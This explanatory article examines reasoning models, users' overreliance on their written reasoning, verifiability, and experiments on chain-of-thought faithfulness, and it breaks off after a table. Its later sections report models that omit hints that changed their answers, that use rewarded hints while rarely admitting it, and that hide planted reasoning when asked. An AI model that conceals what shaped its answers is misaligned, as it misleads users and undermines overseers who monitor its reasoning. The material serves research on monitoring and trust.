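# AI that imitates human problem solving: overreliance, loss of verifiability and safeguards

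## What it means for AI to imitate human problem solving

A reasoning model is a language model (a program that generates text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The steps read much like a person working out a problem on paper. The model splits the question into parts, tries an approach, drops it and tries another. OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024, and other leading companies followed. Reasoning models were far better than their predecessors at mathematics, programming and science. Users now also often get a plausible argument along with the answer.

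University of Edinburgh AI researchers Pasquale Minervini, Edoardo Ponti and Nikolay Malkin assessed OpenAI's o1 in *AI that mimics human problem solving big advance* (November 2024), an article for the general public in The Conversation. They considered the model a possible step forward, mostly because it scaled up older ideas, but objected to its opacity. OpenAI does not let users examine the model's reflection on its own reasoning. Users also cannot inspect the knowledge behind an answer, so they cannot correct the facts, assumptions or methods of deduction that went into it. The three wrote that o1 may therefore give answers that look correct and "reasoning that appears sound" when both are fundamentally flawed.

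They had no measurements, and they wrote when outsiders had to guess how o1 worked. The worry is still reasonable, and judging it requires some knowledge of what the written steps are and where they come from.

### One sum, step by step

A language model computes how likely each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. Chain of thought is a technique that uses this loop to have a model solve a problem in written intermediate steps.

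*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the technique with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a sample problem with only its answer, the model incorrectly answered 27. When the sample also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

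Writing down intermediate results helps a model because they become part of the text it works from. Once it has written the 3, it only has to add 6, whereas to answer at once it would have to get from the question to the final number without any intermediate result. A harder problem gets more steps and therefore more computation.

Extra computation does not fully explain why writing out steps helps, as Wei and colleagues showed with a set of controls. They tested LaMDA, a Google model, on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. LaMDA solved 6.5% of the problems when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote its steps first. With a row of dots in place of the steps it solved 6.4%, so extra length alone did not help. With the steps placed after the answer it solved 6.1%. The steps helped only when they came before the answer, which is good evidence that the model uses them. The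 results do not show that the steps record everything the model computed, and Wei and colleagues called a full account of the computation behind an answer an open question.

They also read a sample of the steps by hand. Of 50 correct answers, 48 had correct reasoning and two were reached by chance. Of 50 wrong answers, 46% had reasoning that was almost right, with only a minor error such as an arithmetic slip or a missing step. The sample was small and the model is now very old, but these almost-right cases should concern anyone who plans to catch errors by reading, because an argument with one slip looks a lot like an argument with none.

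### From a prompt to a training method

The idea of making models put things into words predates 2022. Minervini and colleagues trace it to Jacob Andreas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Learning with Latent Language*, Andreas and colleagues (2017) had models learn new tasks by searching for a description in ordinary language. For *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling and colleagues (2017) assembled 100,000 samples of algebra questions, answers and written derivations, so that a model could learn to produce its own derivations. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" while they did long addition or traced what a program would do.

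Wei and colleagues showed that a large enough model needed no special training. Eight worked examples in the prompt raised the score of PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K. A few months later, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the examples too. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then used a second prompt to extract the answer. This raised accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%, but brought no gain on commonsense questions.

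A prompt only draws out what a model can already do. Reinforcement learning goes further by adjusting the model itself according to how well its attempts turn out. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, reports that the company trained the model's chain of thought this way. It also reports that o1 solved 74% of problems on the AIME, an exam for the strongest American high school mathematicians, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. The post gives hardly any detail about the training. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe with a surprisingly simple core in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

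For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A program compares each final answer with the known correct one, or, for a coding problem, runs the code against test cases. A correct attempt earns a reward, and so does one that puts its reasoning and its answer between the required markers. The training software then scores each attempt against the other 15:

*advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

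Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 have the right answer. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The software makes the tokens in the right attempts somewhat more probable and those in the wrong attempts somewhat less so, but limits how much any one update can change the model. Then it moves on to new questions. Over 10,400 such rounds, with 32 questions in each, the AIME score of DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

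The attempts also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands and began to include passages that revisited earlier steps. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. DeepSeek had supplied no demonstrations of self-checking at this stage. Minervini and colleagues had wondered how much of o1's ability came from self-improvement and how much from expert-annotated examples. R1-Zero shows that a model can get very far without such examples, though it does not settle the question for o1.

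The reward depends only on the final answer and the format, and DeepSeek deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning that leads to the answer. An attempt that reaches the right number by accident gets the same reward as one that derives it. The procedure therefore does not reward steps for being true or for being possible for a person to follow.

R1-Zero's reasoning steps were hard to follow and mixed English and Chinese, sometimes within a single answer. To make R1, the public version, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples written in a conversational, human-sounding style, then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the more readable text.

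So the developer added some of the likeness to human thinking for the reader's benefit. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and R1's history fits that view fairly well. The controls with LaMDA suggest that the steps still help the model solve problems. But a text that sounds like a careful person is weak evidence that similar reasoning produced it.

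Minervini and colleagues also remarked that versions of o1 failed some mathematical problems that a capable 12-year-old can solve. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes tests that support this, in which Apple's researchers lowered models' scores by adding details such as a few kiwis being smaller than average, though they still count toward the total. The remark is now badly out of date for the best models. By January 2026, a system from the start-up Harmonic, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved one of Paul Erdős's problems, according to The Star's *Does AI create new ideas, or just repeat old ones?* (2026). Such progress makes the worry about reasoning that merely looks sound more pressing, because far fewer readers can spot a mistake in advanced mathematics than in simple arithmetic.

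### What the user gets to read

People use "the model's reasoning" to mean three different texts. The reasoning trace is the full text of the steps the model produced, including false starts. A reasoning summary is a shortened rewriting of that trace. An after-the-fact explanation is a justification the model writes after the answer is fixed, such as when a user receives "9" and asks why.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) found, well before chain-of-thought prompting, that it matters whether a model gives its answer or its explanation first. The models read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. One model chose a label and then explained it. Two others wrote an explanation first, and a separate network chose the label from that explanation alone. The label-first model was right slightly more often, 84% of the time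 against 82%. But when the researchers read 100 of its explanations, they judged only 35% correct among the cases where the label was right. For the two explanation-first models, the figures over all 100 cases were 50% and 64%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers had picked the label-first model for its labels and the others for their explanations. Still, the results show that a model can usually choose the right label and often fail to justify it.

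OpenAI chose to show users of o1 a summary of the model's reasoning trace and keep the trace itself private. It wanted to monitor the trace for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user, and this requires that the model not be trained to make the trace polite or compliant. The company did not want to show customers a trace that nobody had cleaned up. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

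Showing users a summary of a model's reasoning trace, rather than the trace itself, has become the norm. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all showed what appeared to be summaries, while DeepSeek's R1 showed the trace itself. Users can also get an after-the-fact explanation from any chatbot by asking for one.

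### Two complaints that people run together

People make two complaints about reasoning models, that users cannot see the reasoning and that they believe the reasoning they do see. The programmer Simon Willison made the first complaint as soon as o1 came out. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he found it frustrating that customers pay for the hidden tokens and never learn what they were.

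Hiding a model's reflection does not cause its answers to be flawed but convincing, though the Conversation article implies this by linking the two with "consequently". A model can show every step and still be wrong, and showing the steps may make the wrong answer more convincing. Hiding them does remove one chance to catch the mistake. Whether readers use that chance is an empirical question, but in 2024 many people assumed that they would. The University of Washington (2024), explaining o1 to the public that September with a sum about a girl's three apples, said that written steps make an AI's reasoning "more transparent" and let people spot where it went wrong, which is plausible for a problem that simple.

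The remedies also differ. If OpenAI published every reasoning trace, that would resolve Willison's complaint, but users who trust whatever sounds careful would have more such text to trust. Even people who try hard to be open may be unable to publish a full trace. Physics World reported that physicists who had Claude's help with a decade-old mathematical problem published their whole conversation with it, because they believed an AI's "thought processes" should be on the public record when it has a new idea. But that conversation doesn't include the full trace, since users of Anthropic's models see at most a summary of it.

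### The terms, and how they come apart

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. In the apple example, the cafeteria manager over-relies if she accepts the wrong answer, 27, and plans tomorrow's lunch around it. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, so she would accept 9 and reject 27. A manager who distrusts every answer avoids overreliance but still does not rely appropriately, because she also rejects 9.

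*Faithfulness* is how accurately a trace describes what actually produced the answer. If the prompt contained an answer key, and the model copied the 9 from it and then wrote out the subtraction and the addition without mentioning the key, every line would be correct but the trace would be unfaithful. Researchers test for faithfulness by planting hints like this in prompts. *Legibility* is how easily a person can follow a text, whether or not it is faithful or correct. R1-Zero's switches between English and Chinese made its traces less legible. DeepSeek's repairs improved legibility but did not include a test of whether the traces had become more faithful. OpenAI wrote that a hidden chain of thought lets it "read the mind" of the model, provided the chain is both faithful and legible.

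*Verifiability* is a property of the result, not the trace. A result is verifiable if someone other than its producer can establish, with reasonable effort, that it is right. Suppose a model reports two factors of a number with hundreds of digits. Anyone with a computer can multiply them and check the answer almost instantly, even if the model's account of how it found them is unfaithful, illegible or missing. DeepSeek's training recipe depends on questions like this, whose answers a program can check. Someone who asks a model whether to sign a contract usually has no such program, and may have little to go on except how good the argument sounds.

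## Theory: when a written argument helps a reader check, and when it only persuades

Someone who receives an answer and an argument for it can check the argument, work the problem out alone or simply accept the answer. In many experiments, people who saw an AI's explanation accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, or more often, although researchers had long expected explanations to encourage checking. Some researchers attribute this to fixed habits of mind. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose how to respond, and that their choice is sometimes fairly sensible.

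On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, mostly without noticing. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In one, people answered a reading-comprehension question, and working through the AI's explanation was about as laborious as reading the passage. Such an explanation saves no effort, so it gives people no new reason to check. If this account is right, explanations should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, and people should accept fewer wrong answers when a right one is worth more to them.

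### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this on 731 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each maze had one starting point and four possible exits, only one of which was real. A simulated AI suggested an exit. In most of the experiments, the researchers fixed its accuracy at 80%, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

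The first experiment compared small mazes (10 by 10 squares), medium ones (25 by 25) and large ones (50 by 50). Without a highlighted route, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting a route reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. The researchers had also expected a reduction in medium mazes, but the estimated reduction there was too uncertain to confirm this.

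Next they replaced the highlighted route with written directions ("left, up, right"). The directions contained the same information, but people had to match each word to a square. Overreliance was higher than with highlighting and no lower than with no explanation. This result probably matters most for reasoning traces, which are also long texts that a reader has to match to a problem step by step.

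A third, exploratory experiment instead turned the route blue after it crossed a wall. People who saw this accepted none of the wrong suggestions, but only 15 people did. In a fourth experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The last experiment measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. They could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or earn less and see the route as well. The software adjusted the lower offer towards the point where they had no preference. They gave up about 19 credits more for highlighted routes than for written directions.

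These results give good reason to think that the effort of checking affects overreliance, at least in mazes. The first three experiments share many participants, so they are not independent confirmations. A more serious limit is that every mistake was visible in the explanation, which isn't guaranteed for a model's written argument. The team had also tried the idea on questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped both studies early because no large effect appeared. It suspected that even the longer passages were too easy to skim. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) notes that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than the task itself, and quotes Vasconcelos as saying "Maybe we need to build some."

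### Explanations as certificates

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept a particular answer only to the extent that it lets them verify that answer. They compare useful explanations to what computer scientists call certificates. Finding a way to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match can require an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished colouring border by border. A highlighted route through a maze is similarly easy to check.

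A review of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies compared how well a person and an AI did together with how well each did alone. In five tasks, the AI's explanation let people verify its answer, and the team did better than either alone in all five. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and the team did better in only three. In those three, people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores also did better than either alone.

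The split is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, after the results were known. The five tasks also differ from most of the others in more than their explanations. They include mazes and factual questions, while many of the others ask for predictions that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. The maze experiments are better evidence because the task stayed the same and only the explanation changed.

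An explanation's form matters less than whether it lets the reader confirm the answer. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born. But highlighted praise from the opening lines of a film review doesn't show that the review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

An explanation can also verify less than a reader assumes. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest. A valid route to one exit shows that a person can get out that way, but not whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld conjecture that such a route would not help people do better, while the shortest routes to all three exits would. A lot of practical advice is similar, in that a trace may show that a plan would work but not whether another plan would work better.

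A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so a reader who finds a flaw still has to solve the problem to learn whether the conclusion is true.

A written argument can therefore help a reader check a single decision even if it isn't faithful to how the decision was reached. A proof is still a proof if its author first solved the problem on a hunch, and the factors of a huge number are easy to check however the model found them. Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that a reader can check the decision. A complete list of the numerical weights in a large statistical model would be perfectly faithful, but almost useless to a bank clerk deciding on one loan.

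### When checking pays

A simple formula brings these ideas together. Checking is worthwhile when

*(1 − p) × d × L > c*

Here *p* is the probability that the AI is right, *d* is the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, *L* is the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* is the cost of checking. The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average.

Suppose, for illustration, that an error costs $100, a check costs $4, and a check catches half of all errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a check saves 0.10 × 0.5 × $100 = $5 on average, so it is worth doing. If the AI is right 98% of the time, a check saves only $1, which is less than it costs. A sensible user then stops checking and catches none of the remaining errors.

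With these numbers, the user stops checking once accuracy passes 92%, so a more accurate system can leave the user with more missed errors. A user who checks 100 answers from the 90% system catches five of the ten errors and misses five. If the system improves to 93%, the user stops checking and misses all seven. The user is still better off, because the effort of checking would have outweighed the benefit. But if the errors harm somebody else, such as a doctor's patient, the user may count only part of the loss and check too little.

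A trace can change this calculation by lowering *c*, as the highlighted routes did. If a check takes half a unit instead of 4, checking is worthwhile again even at 98% accuracy. A trace can also raise *d* by making errors easier to notice, as the blue line did. In the 98% example, raising *d* would not be enough without also lowering *c*, because even a perfect check would save only 2 units and would still take 4.

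The trace may instead only raise the reader's estimate of *p*. A user who comes to believe that the 90% system is right 98% of the time will skip worthwhile checks, even though the answers are no better. Greater confidence can be justified if the traces behind right answers look better than those behind wrong ones, and readers can then use the difference to decide where to check. If both look equally good, the trace persuades readers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A trace can also make checking harder, because a long one takes longer to read and a misleading one may lead the checker into the same mistake.

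### Why readers misjudge the odds

The formula assumes that users have reasonable estimates of *p* and *d*. Psychologists have known for decades that people make predictable errors in such estimates.

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own attention. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events it failed to flag, which students without it usually caught, and followed its wrong instructions when accurate instruments contradicted them. This is partly because a reliable aid makes close attention less worthwhile. But the instruments were right in front of them, so the effort of checking can hardly be the whole explanation.

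Processing fluency is the ease with which people take something in, and what reads easily tends to feel true. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read. Reasoning models write smooth, orderly prose whether or not they are right, so fluency can raise a reader's estimate of *p* for wrong answers too.

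People also overestimate how well they understand things. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower afterwards. Someone who reads a trace seldom has to explain it this way. They may follow every sentence, feel they have checked the argument and overestimate *d*, the chance that they would have noticed a mistake.

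*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to reasoning traces. Before running their experiment, the researchers predicted that full traces would produce at least as much trust and confidence as summaries, and both more than a bare answer. They also warn that users may credit themselves with the AI's competence. Their reading of the cost-benefit account is less reliable. They take it to predict that effortful explanations reduce misplaced reliance, but the maze experiments found nearly the opposite, since the effortful written directions did not help.

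Sometimes the mere presence of a reason is persuasive. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, in which people asked others to let them go first at a photocopier. They succeeded more often when they added "because I have to make copies", which gives no reason for going first. The empty reason stopped working when the favour was large, which fits the idea that people pay more attention when more is at stake. Explanations do not always persuade, though. In the mazes, written directions did not raise overreliance above the level for bare suggestions. But the directions were lists of turns rather than fluent prose, so this result is only mildly reassuring about traces.

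### Counting right and wrong acceptances separately

To tell whether an explanation informs people or only persuades them, researchers need to measure both the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept. An informative explanation widens the gap between these shares, while one that only persuades raises both.

A single accuracy score can hide whether a written argument helps a reader check answers or only persuades. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a reader who cannot tell which are right accepts 70% of each kind. The reader judges 62 answers correctly, by accepting 56 right ones and rejecting 6 wrong ones. If a persuasive argument then leads the reader to accept 90% of each kind, the number of correct judgements rises to 74, because most of the answers are right. The reader is no better at telling right from wrong and now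 accepts 18 wrong answers instead of 14.

Figures from a study by Palod and colleagues imply that people who saw a full trace accepted roughly the same share of the wrong answers as people who saw only the answer, 55% and 53%. The study also reports a "false trust" score, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This score was 42% with the trace and 47% without it, because people with the trace accepted many more of the right answers.

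The two rates measure how well people sort the AI's answers, but not what happens after they reject one. Fok and Weld imagine two people who accept every right answer from an AI and reject every wrong one. The AI is right only 10% of the time. Working alone, one person is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. With the AI's help, they reach 82% and 55% accuracy.

Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by how each answer turns out. Someone who is right 60% of the time does well to defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, but the usual definition calls this overreliance whenever the AI is wrong. They would rather ask whether the person relied on whichever party was more likely to be right. That is a fairer way to judge the person, but it doesn't make the accepted errors less harmful, so it is still worth knowing how often people accept wrong answers.

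### What a trace is

How much a reader can learn from a trace also depends on what sort of text it is, and here researchers disagree.

Some forty researchers from universities, safety institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue that a model's chain of thought shows part of its computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) bases this on the design of the transformer, the network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it as a token and then processes that token. Any long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text, which acts as the model's working memory. People can by default understand this text because models learn from human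 writing.

Korbak and colleagues accept that traces show only part of a model's reasoning. A model can do some reasoning without writing it down, and on easier tasks it may write out steps only from habit. It could also start using words in ways that people cannot decode. They want automated monitors to scan traces for signs of intended misbehaviour, which can be useful even if those signs appear only some of the time. A user who wants to know whether one answer is right needs more than that. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether companies should show traces to users, because public exposure might push companies to train traces to look safe.

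Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the text need not mean anything to a reader in order to help the model. Since training usually rewards only the final answer, any intermediate text that makes a right answer more likely will do. They suggest, as a speculation, that a trace works like an addition to the prompt:

*P(right answer | task + added text) > P(right answer | task)*

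This inequality can hold even if the added text is not a valid argument or not in a human language. Traces sound human because models imitate human writing, and their readability "may be accidental". When DeepSeek's R1 writes "aha", the only difference for the next step is one more token in the text, whereas a person who says it may have had a sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that trust should come from checking the solution itself. Their objection does not extend to research on how the tokens help the model, or to commands to outside software, which must have a definite meaning to work.

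Their most vivid evidence is that models learned to solve mazes well from traces belonging to other mazes. But those traces were rigidly formatted search records. A large model trained on ordinary writing is more likely to use words in their ordinary senses, as Korbak and colleagues point out. The argument from the transformer's design shows only that information must pass through the text. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can read that information correctly.

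Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a model's reasoning trace is not an explanation by itself, though it may become part of one after further tests. They call a trace faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and the trace omits nothing important that influenced the answer. A researcher can test for dependence by replacing a step with its opposite, since a step is irrelevant if the answer stays the same.

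In one example, a model copies a wrong total for the lengths of a triangle's three sides from a hint in the prompt and never mentions the hint. A reader could catch the error by adding the three lengths, but could not tell from the model's reasoning trace that it came from the hint.

Barez and colleagues also appeal to the transformer's design, but they stress that the network processes information along many routes at once, while a written account runs in a single line. The account may therefore describe one route and omit others that also affected the answer. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. They would keep using traces to communicate, but would separately test what the traces reveal.

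This position is compatible with that of Korbak and colleagues, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers. Both groups consider traces informative but incomplete and differ mainly in emphasis. Kambhampati and colleagues disagree more deeply, since they doubt that a trace's words need to mean what they appear to mean.

How much the dispute matters depends on the decision. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then justifies the diagnosis from textbook medicine. A doctor can check that justification against the patient in front of her, and on Fok and Weld's account this is all she needs. Barez and colleagues reply that such justifications can encourage too much trust and hide systematic biases. This concern matters most when a hospital is deciding whether to use the model on thousands of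 patients, because the hospital needs to know what the diagnoses actually depend on.

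## Experiments on models: does the written reasoning show what produced the answer?

A hospital can't learn what a model's diagnoses depend on by reading its reasoning traces alone, because the traces may be unreliable. Researchers therefore interfere with the model and compare what it does with and without the interference. Some plant a misleading hint in the question and check whether the trace mentions it. Others alter a step and let the model continue, or run the model many times from the same point to see which steps made its answer more likely. These experiments measure different things, so a trace can score well on one and badly on another.

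### Planting a hint in the question

A hint test asks a model the same question twice, first without a hint and then with one. Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question with four options. The researcher asks again, but adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model now answers B, the hint very probably changed its answer, and the researcher checks whether the written reasoning mentions the professor. If it discusses only chemistry, it has left out the likely reason the answer changed.

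Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before reasoning models existed. They added biasing features to prompts, such as sample questions whose answers followed a pattern. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these features shifted the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the written explanations never mentioned them. The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* says the result refutes the simplest picture, in which the question affects the written reasoning and only the written reasoning affects the answer.

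Two years later, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When Chen and colleagues rewarded models for using the hints during training, the models used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

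Young then extended the test to 12 open models, which anyone can download. Each of 498 questions came with six hints, one at a time, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint cited the Stanford professor, and another told the model that it had picked the option in an earlier conversation. Others put the option in a tag that looked like an answer key, described what an automated grader expected, or claimed that somebody had got the answer through unauthorised access. The last hint contained no text and only moved the wrong option to position A.

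The five written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs. Claude Sonnet 4 was used as a judge and classified the trace as openly relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The table shows this rate by model. Its last column comes from a companion study, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which searched the trace and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint.

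| Model | Trace openly relied on the hint, judged by Claude (%) | Same, judged by keywords and a panel of models (%) | Hint words in the trace but not in the visible answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | 92.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 | 88.3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 96.0 | 94.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | 23.7 |
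| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 91.2 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | 19.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8 | 75.1 | 36.9 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9 | 67.4 | 32.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9 | 80.2 | 58.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3 | 66.5 | 43.7 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | 32.6 |

Estimates of how often a model's reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer vary widely. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues put the rate at 39%, while Young's two methods of judging put it at 75% and 95%. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge applied a broader standard, and that the model itself may have changed since the earlier test. Rankings also depend on the method of judging, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often its reasoning mentioned the hint. It seems safe to conclude that many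 models sometimes leave out a hint that changed their answer, but not to treat any one rate as a fixed property of a model.

How often the traces acknowledged using a hint varied with the kind of hint. Claude judged that they openly relied on the supposed earlier conversation in 35.5% of cases, on the professor in 53.9%, and on the stolen answer in 79.4%. The stolen-answer hint included an instruction to use the information, which may be why the traces mentioned it so often. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern is general, tests with wrong hints overstate how often traces acknowledge correct ones.

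The hints about professors and earlier answers resemble what people ordinarily type. Someone who writes "I think it's B, but please check" has given the model a hint, and may take the resulting argument for B as independent confirmation.

Most users also don't see the trace. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a hint, Young found hint words in the trace but none in the visible answer, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had hint words in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 visible answers. The word lists included everyday terms such as "source" and "evaluation", which a long trace can contain by chance, so the true gap may be smaller. But the measured gap is very large for some models, and their users would learn almost nothing about the hint from the answer alone. Young did not test the trace summaries that commercial products show, which might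 or might not mention the hint.

### Incomplete or false?

Suppose the trace for the chemistry question contains five steps about reaction rates and doesn't mention the professor's hint. The model may have taken B from the hint and written the steps only to justify it. Or the hint may have made the model more likely to consider points that favour B, and those points then led it to the answer. In the second case, the trace omits a cause, but the steps it contains helped produce the answer.

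Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse these possibilities, because any written account of a network's parallel computation has to leave things out. They gave hints to three small non-reasoning models, and at least 80% of the traces failed the usual test. They then ran other tests on the failed traces.

One test replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been using the trace. With the professor hint, the answer changed for 20–40% of the failed traces from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, and mostly for under 20% of those from the other two models. Another test used extra training to make the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For half or more of the Llama traces that could be tested this way, unlearning at least one of the steps changed the answer.

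Their most informative experiment separated the hint from the trace. They took a trace that the model had written under the influence of the hint but that never mentioned it, and attached it to the original question with the hint removed. The effect that passes through the trace is then

*P(hinted answer | plain question, trace written under the hint) − P(hinted answer | plain question, original trace)*

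With the professor hint, this was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, so the trace carried some of the professor's influence without mentioning him. The trace helped produce the answer, but its reasoning was slanted towards a wrong one, and nothing in it revealed the slant. A reader who knew enough chemistry could still find the bad step.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many traces for the same question and calculated the chance that at least one in 16 would mention the hint. For the professor hint this reached about 90% with Google's Gemma-3-4B, though it stayed below 50% with the two Llama models. They take the rise as a sign that many omissions are accidents of compression. That is too generous. If each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

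*1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89*

A model that nearly always leaves out the hint can therefore score close to 90%, but a user normally reads one trace, not 16. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in tags or visual marks. In a later version of the paper, Zaman and Srivastava included reasoning models and again found that many traces that failed the hint test passed a different test.

They are still right that a failed hint test shows only that the trace left out one influence, not that the remaining sentences are false or that the model ignored them. The omission matters most to a reader like the hospital, which may be looking for a hidden influence such as a patient's race.

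### Asking the model why

Users who distrust an answer often ask the model to explain it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested such after-the-fact explanations by planting the hint in the reasoning trace itself, so they could be sure it was there.

The researchers used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without intervention, the models included the expected item, in this example Albert Einstein, more than 99% of the time. The researchers then started the reasoning trace with a sentence telling the model to leave Einstein out. An extreme version gave hatred of humans as the reason, and a milder one said that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The model continued as though it had written the sentence itself and gave its list. The researchers then asked it why it hadn't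 mentioned Einstein.

| Model | Still named the item, extreme reason (%) | Still named the item, mild reason (%) | Disclosed the extreme reason (%) | Disclosed the mild reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

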